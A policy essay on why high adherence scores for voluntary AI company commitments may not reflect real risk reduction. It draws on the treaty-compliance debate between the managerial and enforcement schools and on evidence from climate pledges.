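# Measuring whether high adherence to voluntary commitments reflects real risk reduction

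## What an adherence score measures and what it leaves out

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to act in a stated way, with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. Since 2023, much of the world's policy on artificial intelligence has relied on such promises, which companies make to governments about how they will test, secure and report on their systems. Adherence, called "compliance" in studies of treaties, is the degree to which a signatory does what the text of its commitment says. One measure of it is the number of promises that companies have kept. A high figure may mean that companies changed their behaviour and the risk fell, or that the promises required very little.

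Suppose AI companies make two pledges. The first is to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release, and 95% of releases meet it. The second is to guard model weights (the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) against theft by the companies' own staff, and only half of the sites that hold weights meet it. The testing pledge has much higher adherence. But if nearly all the companies were already testing their models before the pledge, and hardly any were guarding against insiders, the security pledge may have reduced risk far more.

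Both patterns also occur outside AI. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points to the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, and the quotas changed almost nothing. His opposite case is Los Angeles, which failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act. Even so, the number of days on which its ozone exceeded the federal limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60, by an official estimate, in 1999. Raustiala concedes that other things also changed in those years, but few people would say the law had no effect.

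He concludes that evidence of compliance alone is "largely meaningless", because states write the rules they comply with and can set them at whatever level they like. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, raised a similar worry about AI companies in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), saying that they are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

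### The AI commitments, and who needs to judge them

Four sets of AI commitments are relevant here. The oldest dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House on matters such as adversarial testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). In May 2024, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies said they would not develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, and would each publish a safety framework before the next summit.

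Those frontier safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, are themselves commitments. The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which six companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits. At a White House meeting on 3 December, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies accepted target dates for the first steps.

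Governments have the most obvious need to know what adherence to these promises is worth, because the promises often stand in for law. The 2023 commitments were to run until regulation covered the same ground, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the text of the 2026 accord leaves open that its measures could later become law. A legislature that sees 95% adherence might reasonably wait if the promises changed what companies do, but the case for waiting is much weaker if they only described existing habits. The case for copying the same text into a statute would be weaker too, because the law would mostly bind companies to what they already do. Investors are more narrowly concerned with a company's exposure to a costly accident, which depends on its actual practices, and a good score for publishing documents is a poor guide to those. Members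 of the public bear much of the risk but can inspect almost none of the practices, so a headline percentage may be all they see.

### From a written policy to a lower risk

The percentage itself depends on how the promises are divided and counted. Simmons (1998) observes in *Compliance with International Agreements* that a rate of compliance with standing rules has no clear denominator, and the AI promises have the same problem. To score the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues had to break eight loosely worded promises into 30 yes-or-no items. Seven items concern public reporting and two concern bounties for outsiders who find flaws. All 30 count equally, so a company with thorough documentation gains more than one with a generous bounty programme. Equal weighting is defensible, but the score should not be read as weighted by risk.

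The items also differ in how directly they relate to risk reduction. Scholars of environmental agreements often divide an agreement's effects into outputs, outcomes and impacts, a usage that *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* records alongside several rival ones. An output is a rule or a document, such as a company's written policy on who may copy model weights. An outcome is a change in what people do, such as fewer employees actually being able to copy the weights. An impact is a change in the problem itself, such as a lower chance that somebody steals the weights. An output may not lead to an impact, because staff may ignore the policy, or follow it while thieves get in some other way.

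A promise can apply to any point on this chain, and the meaning of the score depends heavily on which one. A company that promises to publish a safety framework has fully kept that promise once it publishes one. Its perfect score shows that it delivered the output, not the outcome or the impact.

Three further terms describe what adherence leaves out. Depth is how far a commitment requires a signatory to depart from what it would have done anyway. The idea comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which argues that states keep most treaties because most require only modest departures. Measuring depth requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the commitment.

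Additionality is the share of the practice carried out that would not have happened without the commitment. Unlike depth, which is a property of the commitment's text, additionality depends on what happened afterwards, so a demanding commitment that everybody ignores is deep but has no additionality.

Effectiveness is how far a commitment reduces the problem that prompted it. Adipudi and Kim (2024), in *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, use the word in roughly this sense, but much of the treaty literature does not. Raustiala uses it to mean only the desired change in behaviour, because so many things influence a complex international problem that separating them is often impossible. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, likewise calls a law effective when a state would have acted differently without it. This narrower definition is easier to work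 with, but it is not enough for AI safety, because a company can change its behaviour a great deal, at real expense, in ways that do little to prevent a disaster.

### Three factors

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies for MIT Technology Review a year after the 2023 promises, had two doubts about them. He could not tell whether the companies would have taken the same measures anyway, and he wanted to see that the measures were having the desired effect. Put those doubts next to the adherence score and the result is a simple product:

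**risk reduction = adherence × additionality × the share of risk that the practice removes**

Adherence is how much of the promised practice the companies carry out. Additionality is how much of that they do because of the promise. The last factor is the fraction of the risk that would disappear if they carried out the practice in full. The table applies the formula to the testing pledge and the security pledge, using only invented numbers.

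| | Testing pledge | Security pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 95% | 50% |
| Additionality | 5% | 60% |
| Share of risk that the full practice removes | 20% | 20% |
| Risk reduction due to the pledge | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.20 = about 1% | 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 6% |

With about half the adherence, the security pledge does about six times as much good.

On these numbers, testing protects people more than the security measures do, even though the testing pledge contributed less. Testing removes 19% of the risk (0.95 × 0.20) and the security measures remove 10%, but about 18 of testing's 19 points would have been there without any pledge. If both pledges lapsed and companies returned to their old habits, the risk reduction from testing would fall by one percentage point and that from security by six. The formula measures what the commitment contributed, which is what a government needs to know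 when it decides whether to rely on commitments.

If *a* is the level of practice after signing and *b* is the level that would have prevailed without the commitment, both as fractions of the full practice, then additionality is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. Multiplying additionality by adherence gives *a* − *b*, the difference that the commitment made. If the text requires the full practice, its depth is 1 − *b*, which is the largest difference it can make. For the testing pledge, *b* is about 0.90, so even full adherence would reduce risk by only about 2%. For the security pledge, *b* is 0.20 and the maximum reduction is 16%. Bringing the last few laggards into compliance with the testing pledge could add about one percentage point of risk reduction, while full adherence to the security pledge could add ten.

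Multiplying factors like this is ordinary practice in public health. *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction*, an evaluation from Zambia of a compression garment for women with severe bleeding around childbirth, computes an impact score by multiplying reach by effectiveness. Reach was the share of participating facilities that used the garment (88%). Effectiveness was the share of uses that were clinically appropriate (97%), which measures good practice rather than lives saved. Anyone who assesses AI commitments will be tempted to make the same substitution, because it is much easier to observe how well a company carried out a practice than what the practice prevented.

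### Where the product misleads

The three factors, compliance, ambition and participation, affect one another. At climate talks in Bonn in 2015, the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky warned that greater compliance might gain nothing if it meant lower ambition or lower participation, in remarks published by the ASU College of Law. Negotiators can nearly always raise the adherence rate by asking for less. An assessor who assumes a higher value for one factor and holds the others fixed is probably describing a commitment that nobody would have signed.

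Companies also don't leave promises undone at random. Suppose a commitment lists ten measures, five of which a company already had in place, and the company carries out exactly those five. Adherence is 50%, but additionality is zero because the company was already doing everything it did under the commitment. Multiplying adherence by the share of listed measures that were new, also 50%, would wrongly credit the commitment with a quarter of the full practice.

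Something like this seems to have happened with the 2023 promises. In the scores that Wang and colleagues compiled, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they were members of a government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. The scores are based on public documents, and companies have reasons not to disclose security work, so some may have done more than their scores show. Still, an assessor has to estimate additionality for the parts that a company carried out, rather than use an estimate for the promise as a whole.

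Carrying out half of a practice also does not always remove half the risk. Using the product assumes that protection increases evenly with adherence, but some kinds of protection depend on the weakest point. If a company guards one copy of its weights and leaves another unguarded, a thief will target the unguarded copy. That could lower the security pledge's 6% considerably, conceivably below the 1% for testing.

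The formula also has no term for participation, so it leaves out companies that never signed. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015) treats the effectiveness of an international regime as a function of participation as well as ambition and compliance. To estimate the worldwide effect, an assessor must calculate the figure for each company, weight it by that company's share of the total risk, and enter zero for each company that didn't sign, unless there is evidence that the commitment influenced it too.

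None of this makes the decomposition useless. It is a way of keeping apart several questions that a single percentage runs together, and they call for different evidence. An assessor can take them as five checks:

1. Score adherence: compare what each signatory did with what the text requires.
2. Test whether the practice is real, or whether the company has satisfied the wording on paper and little else.
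3. Estimate how much change the commitment demanded, given what signatories were already doing and were likely to do next.
4. Isolate the commitment's own effect from other causes, including the possibility that the companies that signed were the careful ones to begin with.
5. Ask whether the practice, carried out properly, lowers the risk.

The first two checks determine the adherence figure, the next two determine additionality, and the fifth determines the share of risk removed. Wang and colleagues propose that companies supply part of the evidence themselves, for example in a transparency report six months after signing that makes clear what they changed because of the commitment. Doing the checks in this order also saves work. If the third check shows that every signatory was already doing what it promised and had no plans to stop, the product is close to zero however much the practice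 reduces risk, and there is little point in commissioning a study of the commitment's effect.

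## Why high compliance can reflect modest promises

In the early 1990s, scholars of international law and international relations began to argue over why states keep their treaties, which most of them agreed states usually do. One group, which its critics called the managerial school, took this record as evidence that treaties work without coercion and that a state in breach mostly needs help. The enforcement school replied that states had kept their promises because they had promised little, and that more demanding promises would need penalties. A high score on a set of company pledges can be interpreted in the same two ways.

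### Why states might comply without penalties

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out the managerial case. They admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. For example, they point out that Iraq had always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but had invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to add these up. So they take as a working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and give reasons to find it plausible.

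One reason for high compliance is that officials have too little time to keep reweighing the pros and cons of every treaty, so they follow the rule until somebody shows them that circumstances have changed. Bureaucracies also operate by rules, so an official who proposes an outright violation has to work hard to persuade others.

States also have an interest in complying. International law binds a state only with its consent, and by the time a government signs a treaty it has usually shaped the text to suit itself. Before the negotiations on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the US State Department drafted a position that nine other departments, agencies and councils then had to clear. Chayes and Chayes argue that this process can even change what officials see as the national interest. Norms matter too, because many officials feel that their government ought to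 keep its word. In support, Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two centuries of US foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who identified only forty interesting cases in which the country seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment.

If states are generally willing to comply, most breaches must have some cause other than a decision to cheat. The managerial school names three. Treaty language is often vague enough for honest parties to read it differently. Some governments lack the money, expertise or control over their own citizens that compliance requires. And social or economic conditions can change in ways no government could have prevented.

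Parties can address these causes of noncompliance by settling disputes about what the text means, giving technical and financial help, and making everyone's conduct more transparent. Transparency reassures each state that the others are not taking advantage of it. It also discourages cheating, because a state gains less from a breach that others will probably discover, even if no sanction follows.

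Penalties look much less attractive on this view. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and often fail. A state that retaliates by breaking the treaty itself may hurt the parties that kept it more than the one that broke it. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work best against weak countries, which makes them look illegitimate. Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty regime doesn't need strict compliance from everybody, only an acceptable level given what the treaty protects.

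They knew that rules can be followed without being effective, and gave the example of whaling quotas, under which whale numbers crashed. Still, they thought compliance was a fair first approximation to effectiveness, since states normally write rules that they expect to help.

This is a strong account of why signatories might keep promises in good faith, and a useful warning against treating every missed AI pledge as bad faith. But one of its premises is that states shape treaties to suit themselves before they sign. If so, a good compliance record may reflect the drafting more than any general willingness to comply.

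### The orchestra and its repertoire

Downs and colleagues start from that objection. They accept most of the managerial school's facts but reject its conclusion about enforcement, and they use a story about school orchestras to explain the problem. A music teacher claims that budget cuts have damaged music education. A sceptical school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both districts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.

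Counting an orchestra's mistakes doesn't show how difficult its music is. An orchestra that can no longer rehearse will avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn instead of Mahler, so its mistakes will stay rare while its performances become less ambitious. In this analogy, mistakes are treaty violations, rehearsals are enforcement, and the difficulty of the piece is the treaty's depth.

States can choose among many possible agreements on a subject, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to be broken. A high compliance rate without enforcement therefore has two possible explanations. States might comply with any agreement, however demanding, without the threat of penalties, or they might sign only agreements that need few penalties. The compliance rate would be the same in either case, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether a more demanding treaty would survive without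 enforcement. To find out, the analyst has to compare treaties of similar depth.

Downs and colleagues would ideally define an agreement's depth as the share of all possible gains from cooperation that it captures. Because nobody can observe that share, they instead use how far the agreement departs from what would have happened without it, a measure they call crude.

The argument also depends on what parties gain by breaking an agreement. Some agreements solve coordination problems, such as which rules air traffic controllers should use, and nobody gains by breaking a rule once everybody has settled on it. Others resemble a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does best if the others cooperate and it does not. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument would fail if nearly all regulatory treaties were of the first kind, because enforcement would then hardly matter at any depth.

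### Why deeper cuts need harsher punishment

A model of two states that tax each other's imports illustrates the link between a treaty's depth and its enforcement. Without a treaty, each state charges a tariff of 100%. A treaty requires both to cut their tariffs by the same amount. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for some number of periods, and both return to 100%.

A very small cut is almost self-enforcing. At 100%, each state charges the tariff that suits it best given what the other charges, so a small change to its own tariff makes little difference to it. If both cut to 99%, each loses almost nothing from its own cut and gains clearly from the other's, so neither would gain much by cheating. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster and faster because each state moves further from the tariff it would choose for itself, while the benefit from the other side's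 cuts grows more steadily.

The paper's appendix shows this with quadratic payoffs. If both sides cut tariffs by *x*, the treaty's benefit in each period has the form α*x* − β*x*², and the extra gain from cheating for one period has the form γ*x*², where α, β and γ are positive constants. The ratio of the gain to the benefit is γ*x*/(α − β*x*), which rises with *x*, so a deeper cut increases the gain from cheating relative to the benefit that a cheat stands to lose.

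Suppose a cheat gains for one period and the punishment starts in the next. The treaty holds if

**gain from cheating ≤ benefit per period × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)**

where *n* is the length of the punishment and δ is the discount factor, the weight that a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, roughly a 5% interest rate. The sum in brackets is then the largest gain from cheating that a punishment can deter, in multiples of one period's benefit.

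| Length of punishment | Largest gain it deters, in multiples of one period's benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 |
| 2 periods | 1.85 |
| 10 periods | 7.6 |
| 20 periods | 12.2 |
| Permanent | 19 |

In the example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of only two periods. With permanent punishment, the deepest cut the treaty can sustain is 37.19%, which leaves tariffs at about 63%. Together with the table, these figures show that the deeper cut is about seven times as large as the shallow one, but the gain from cheating, relative to the benefit, is at least ten times as large (19 against at most 1.85). If the cut is deeper than 37.19%, a state gains by cheating even if it expects the treaty to end forever as a result.

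The exact ceiling has no empirical meaning because it comes from payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose for illustration. More patient states could sustain deeper agreements. With a discount factor of 0.99, permanent punishment would deter cheating that gained a state up to 99 periods' benefit. The example does establish the direction of the relationship when cheating is tempting.

In the model, punishment only has to make a cheat lose at least as much as it gained. It need not be fair or come from a court. Downs and colleagues count retaliation on other issues, unilateral trade measures and action in domestic courts as enforcement, and they suspect that decentralised penalties often work best. By the same standard, a company that would lose a government contract for breaking a voluntary pledge faces enforcement.

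The argument implies that deeper commitments need more enforcement, so compliance falls with depth only if enforcement does not keep pace. Signatories who foresee this problem will promise only what they can enforce, and their compliance will then be high at whatever depth they have chosen. Whether compliance falls with depth in practice is an empirical question, which later researchers studied statistically.

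If signatories could gain by breaking a promise and faced no penalty for doing so, near-perfect adherence is a reason to suspect that the promise required little of them. It is not proof, since they may have kept a demanding promise out of habit or a sense of duty, as the managerial school would expect.

### How well the cases fit

Downs and colleagues then look for deep agreements that lack enforcement, which should be common if the managerial school is right. They find few in arms control. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both sides could add submarine-launched missiles, and the agreement did little to stop them from improving their existing weapons.

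SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant cuts in launchers and bombers. But it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40% by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons could rise by 50–70%. Jozef Goldblat, who wrote a handbook on arms control, saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and the programmes both sides had already planned. This is strong evidence that the treaty was shallow, because planned programmes are a better guide than existing stocks to what each side would have done without it.

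Three later treaties are harder to reconcile with the view that high compliance reflects modest promises. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) eliminated a class of missiles in Europe. The 1990 treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe (CFE) cut conventional forces dramatically, and the 1991 strategic arms reduction treaty (START) cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and warheads by 40%. None had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that deep agreements needing little enforcement exist, and are inclined to count all three among them. But they doubt that the treaties were as deep as they look, because their depth is measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that was disappearing. They say nobody would measure NATO's effect by comparing Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards.

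That reply works better for START than for INF, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. If analysts explain every deep treaty without penalties as the result of a change in what states wanted, no treaty could count against the theory. An analyst who gives this reply should therefore have evidence of the change that doesn't come from the treaty itself.

Their main environmental example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and they add that most of the cuts came before ratification. That timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because states signed the protocol in September 1987 and it took effect in January 1989, so firms may have cut early in anticipation of the rules.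 The conclusion also applies only to the early protocol, which states later made much stricter.

Broken treaties are also evidence, because a state that breaks a promise evidently found it hard to keep. Self-interest was repeatedly a cause of breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the major powers' warships. This counts against the view that breaches come only from vague wording, lack of capacity and changed circumstances. Some disputes arose because the treaty never defined "naval base" or "fortification", but ambiguity doesn't explain why Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Downs and colleagues also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced, but this is a poor example because Japan started building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

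The United States missed most of Japan's violations, according to the historian Robert Kaufman, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew about or suspected. Better monitoring would have helped only if the United States had responded to what it found. The treaty fits the theory well because it was ambitious and weakly enforced, and its parties often broke it.

Some governments breached the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) even though they were capable of complying. The European Community subsidised oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports, and Japan restricted beef and citrus imports. Few of these governments claimed to be confused about what their partners expected. They were mostly responding to domestic interest groups. Enforcement was weak because either side in a dispute could veto a panel's findings, and members authorised sanctions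 only once in the agreement's history.

When governments agreed to deeper liberalisation in the Uruguay Round and created the World Trade Organization, they also strengthened enforcement. Panels now had deadlines, and their reports took effect unless every member objected. Retaliation became automatic if the offending state neither withdrew the measure nor provided compensation. Depth and enforcement rose together, as the theory predicts, but the same negotiators arranged both at once, so it is hard to tell from this alone whether one made the other possible. Downs and colleagues believe it did, based on the negotiating history. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, particularly in trade.

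Oil pollution is probably the most instructive case. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring equipment, including separate tanks for ballast water. Owners had strong reasons not to install the tanks, which cost money and reduced cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school claimed this as a success for transparency, since an inspector can see a tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator around $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. Near-perfect compliance did accompany a large change in behaviour here, and both easier detection and a serious penalty help to explain it.

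Downs and colleagues chose several of these cases as counterexamples to the managerial school's general claims and do not present them as typical. The cases show that enforcement sometimes matters a great deal, but they cannot show how often it does.

### Other reasons for a shallow agreement

Even if most agreements are shallow, weak enforcement may not be the reason. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two stages. States first bargain over which of several deals to adopt, then face the temptation to cheat on it. A deal is easier to enforce if states care more about the future, detect cheating sooner, gain less from cheating, or suffer more without a deal.

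Caring about the future also makes bargaining harder. A state that expects to live with an agreement for decades has more reason to hold out for better terms, and it loses less by waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, two states discount the future by 10% a year, and the expected delay before they agree is one year in the least efficient equilibrium. With a discount rate of 1%, his formula gives an expected delay of ten years. The patience that allowed deeper tariff cuts in the earlier model can therefore stop states from agreeing on any cuts.

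Fearon accepts that treaties are a biased sample. States that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so studies of negotiations and treaties will tend to find little worry about cheating. But he thinks Downs and colleagues left out a step in their account of arms control. They show that the agreements changed little, but not that leaders felt trapped in shallow agreements by weak enforcement. If weak enforcement had trapped the superpowers in agreements that left both much worse off, their leaders should have been unhappy and looked hard for ways to improve enforcement.

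The history Fearon reviews is mixed. Soviet refusal to allow inspections on its territory hindered serious talks in the 1950s, and satellites later made SALT I possible by letting each side count the other's missiles. But many American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any deal they could get. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. In the SALT I talks, the hardest questions were which missiles would count and who would give way, and enforcement was a smaller obstacle.

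Fearon's criticism does not weaken the warning about compliance scores. SALT I required little, so good compliance with it proves little, whether its signatories feared cheating or could not agree on who should give up more. But the criticism does affect the remedy, because adding penalties to a shallow commitment will not make it more demanding if the signatories could not agree on how to share the burden.

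### Combining help and penalties

Choosing between help and penalties may also be unnecessary. Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, examines the European Union, where governments break rules for reasons that both schools recognise. Some try to avoid required changes that they find burdensome, while others lack the legislative or administrative capacity to act in time.

The EU responds with what Tallberg calls a "management-enforcement ladder". At the bottom, EU funds help poorer regions adjust, new members get extra time, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issues guidance on unclear rules. The Commission also monitors governments and bargains informally with those in breach. If bargaining fails, it can take a government to the European Court of Justice, and the last step is a sanction. Individuals can also claim their EU rights in national courts, which adds to the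 pressure on governments. Tallberg finds that this combination makes most detected violations temporary, and that systems that rely only on help or only on penalties do worse. He finds some support for this in trade, environmental and human rights regimes.

The study measures success by compliance, so it does not show that EU rules were demanding or that they solved the problems they addressed. It does show that an assessor who finds a breach should ask why it happened, because more money or clearer wording will do little if the signatory is avoiding the cost of complying, and a penalty will not give a signatory skills it lacks.

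The EU's independent institutions also give it an unusual advantage. Member states may sue one another for breaking the rules, but they almost never do, because litigation is expensive, awkward and likely to provoke retaliation. They prefer to leave enforcement to the Commission. Tallberg finds that the system is less effective where signatories have to police one another, as they do in most international regimes.

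## Whether compliance falls as commitments demand more

If the enforcement school is right, signatories will break demanding commitments more often than easy ones where penalties are weak. To test this, a researcher needs to know how much each commitment demanded, what a signatory stood to lose by breaking it, and how well signatories kept it. Most available studies cover only two of these, and several use forecasts instead of actual behaviour.

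### Deeper treaties, stronger penalties

George Downs, one of the three scholars behind the orchestra story, published data on the question two years later in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998). The paper covers fifty multilateral environmental agreements from a United Nations register that were in force and signed by the United States. He and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

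The enforcement scores came from the treaty texts. Thirty-five agreements had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, for example because they let other states take "appropriate action". The remaining ten specified a sanction or procedure, fines, or enforcement under domestic law.

The researchers estimated each agreement's depth as the change in states' behaviour between its signing and recent published accounts of its effects. They assumed that without the agreement, states would have kept behaving as they did when they signed it.

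Neither score records whether anybody complied. The depth score also treats demanding agreements that everybody broke as shallow, and a study of compliance would need to identify those cases. Suppose a treaty demands a 50% cut in some pollutant, has no penalties and does not change behaviour. Its depth score is zero because behaviour did not change, so it counts as a shallow agreement with weak enforcement and strengthens the correlation.

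The causation could also run in either direction. Downs takes the result to mean that states insist on penalties before they agree to large changes. But if penalties make states change their behaviour, well-enforced treaties would get high depth scores even if negotiators had assigned penalties at random. Enforcement is important in both explanations, but only the first concerns how negotiators choose what to promise.

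The baseline is another weakness, because it counts changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the treaty. Downs notes that American chemical firms had developed substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals by the time they lobbied for the Montreal Protocol. He calls his measure of depth "admittedly crude" and asks readers to treat the data with scepticism.

He offers only examples as evidence on compliance itself. Eleven international fisheries commissions issued many ambitious but weakly enforced agreements, which had the compliance problems his theory predicts. He also cites the GATT, and suggests that its weak enforcement may have been deliberate. Governments wanted free trade in most years but expected irresistible pressure from some industries in a bad year. They therefore preferred penalties that would discourage frequent breaches but that they could still bear occasionally.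 On that account, governments accepted occasional breaches in order to have an ambitious agreement.

A cleaner test would compare many deep agreements that differ only in whether they have penalties. Downs points out that such a sample hardly exists, because states usually attach penalties to deep agreements. An analyst also can't learn much from how rarely states punish one another, since a penalty that deters everyone never has to be used.

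### Climate pledges that carry no penalty

The 2015 Paris Agreement avoids part of this problem, and it resembles the AI promises more closely than most treaties do. Each government writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and must submit a new one every five years. Outside experts review progress, but nobody can impose a material sanction on a government that misses its target, whether its pledge was bold or modest.

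In *The Ambition Trap*, Tørstad, Hovi and colleagues (2025) found that more ambitious pledges were less likely to be implemented. In a conference version with the same title, Sælen, Tørstad and Hovi write that the most ambitious pledges have a "substantially lower chance of being achieved". The enforcement school would expect this result, but it concerns the pledges' prospects, since most of them run to 2030.

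In an experiment from the same study, people in five large democracies judged hypothetical climate agreements with different features. They cared far more about whether a target was likely to be implemented than about how strict it was. If voters generally think this way, a government has good reason to promise only what it is confident of delivering, even when no treaty body can punish it for falling short.

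NewClimate Institute's *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies* projected that 18 of 25 countries would meet their original emissions pledges, but only 11 would meet the tighter pledges that replaced them. Under existing policies, all 11 were already expected to emit less in 2030 than their new targets allowed, so they could meet those targets without adopting any new policy.

Governments may also pledge less when they are unsure what they can deliver. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg, 2023) studies all the pledges made under the Paris Agreement, which vary greatly in precision. According to a count cited in the paper, 32 of the early pledges set an absolute emissions target, 78 promised a reduction from a projected baseline, nine set a target for emissions intensity, and 35 listed only policies and actions.

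A pledge may be vague because the government lacks the information to know what it can achieve, or because it blurs the pledge on purpose. One theory is that a government short of information will promise less, because it expects criticism at home and abroad if it fails. The data fit this theory, since ambiguous pledges were less ambitious than precise ones, especially in democracies, where voters, courts and campaigners can hold a government to account for failing. In 2019, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by 25% from their 1990 level by 2020.

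Tørstad and Wiborg infer that vague pledges should be easier to keep. Their inference assumes that modest pledges are easier to keep, so it is not independent evidence that they are. The result still matters to an assessor because, if vague pledges also tend to be modest, they will score well both because signatories can meet them with little effort and because outsiders will struggle to prove a breach.

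The newest data come closer to measuring what governments have done. Maamoun and Kornek (2026), in *Compliance with international commitments*, presented preliminary results for 27 individual countries and the 27 members of the European Union, which together produce 77% of greenhouse gas emissions. They used GPT-4 to search national laws, policies and strategies for each target in a country's pledge, then checked its answers by hand. Average compliance was 0.26 when a target had to appear in a law or policy (the strict test) and 0.64 when appearing in a national strategy was enough (the broad test).

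Some countries scored much lower on the strict test than on the broad one. South Africa scored 0.94 on the broad test and 0.17 on the strict one, and Pakistan scored 0.66 and zero. An assessor who accepted strategy documents as proof of compliance would judge these countries very differently from one who required laws. Both tests measure outputs, and neither shows whether emissions fell. The documents come from a database that specialises in food, agriculture and natural resources, so it may miss some laws on energy or industry.

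Maamoun and Kornek have not yet measured ambition, which they list as a next step, so their figures cannot show whether compliance is lower for more demanding pledges. They find that strict compliance is lower in economies that depend more on fossil fuels, which is consistent with governments keeping fewer promises when keeping them costs more.

### The survey that found the opposite

David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg published the main contrary evidence in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022. Between September 2020 and January 2021, they asked 829 climate negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries how ambitious their own country's pledge was, given the country's economic strength, and how confident they were that the country would honour it. Experts who rated their country's pledge as more ambitious also tended to think it more credible.

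The surveyed experts expected governments with bolder pledges to be more likely to keep them. *Will Paris Succeed*, a summary from Victor's university, UC San Diego, states this expectation as fact. That claim also covers only half of the result. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings of ambition with an independent measure, based on what each country would need to do to limit warming to 1.5°C, the relationship reversed, and more ambitious pledges were less credible.

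Victor's explanation, in Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals*, is that the experts judged ambition against what was practical for a country, whereas the scientific measure takes little account of economic and political limits. A pledge can therefore look bold on the scientific measure because it promises more than the government can deliver.

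The positive result has other weaknesses. Each expert rated both ambition and credibility, so one who thought well of a government may have rated it highly on both. Negotiators, most of them government employees, were generally more optimistic than scientists about their own country's compliance. Victor acknowledges that such experts can be overconfident or have reasons to flatter their governments, and says the researchers promised anonymity to limit this. But experts from outside Europe also rated its pledge as highly ambitious and highly credible, so national loyalty cannot fully explain the result.

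The survey found higher expected compliance in poorer countries. In a comment in Tsinghua University's *Editor's notes*, the climate policy scholar Fei Teng said this may reflect hopes of receiving climate finance. If so, the forecasts depend on whether rich countries keep a separate promise to provide it.

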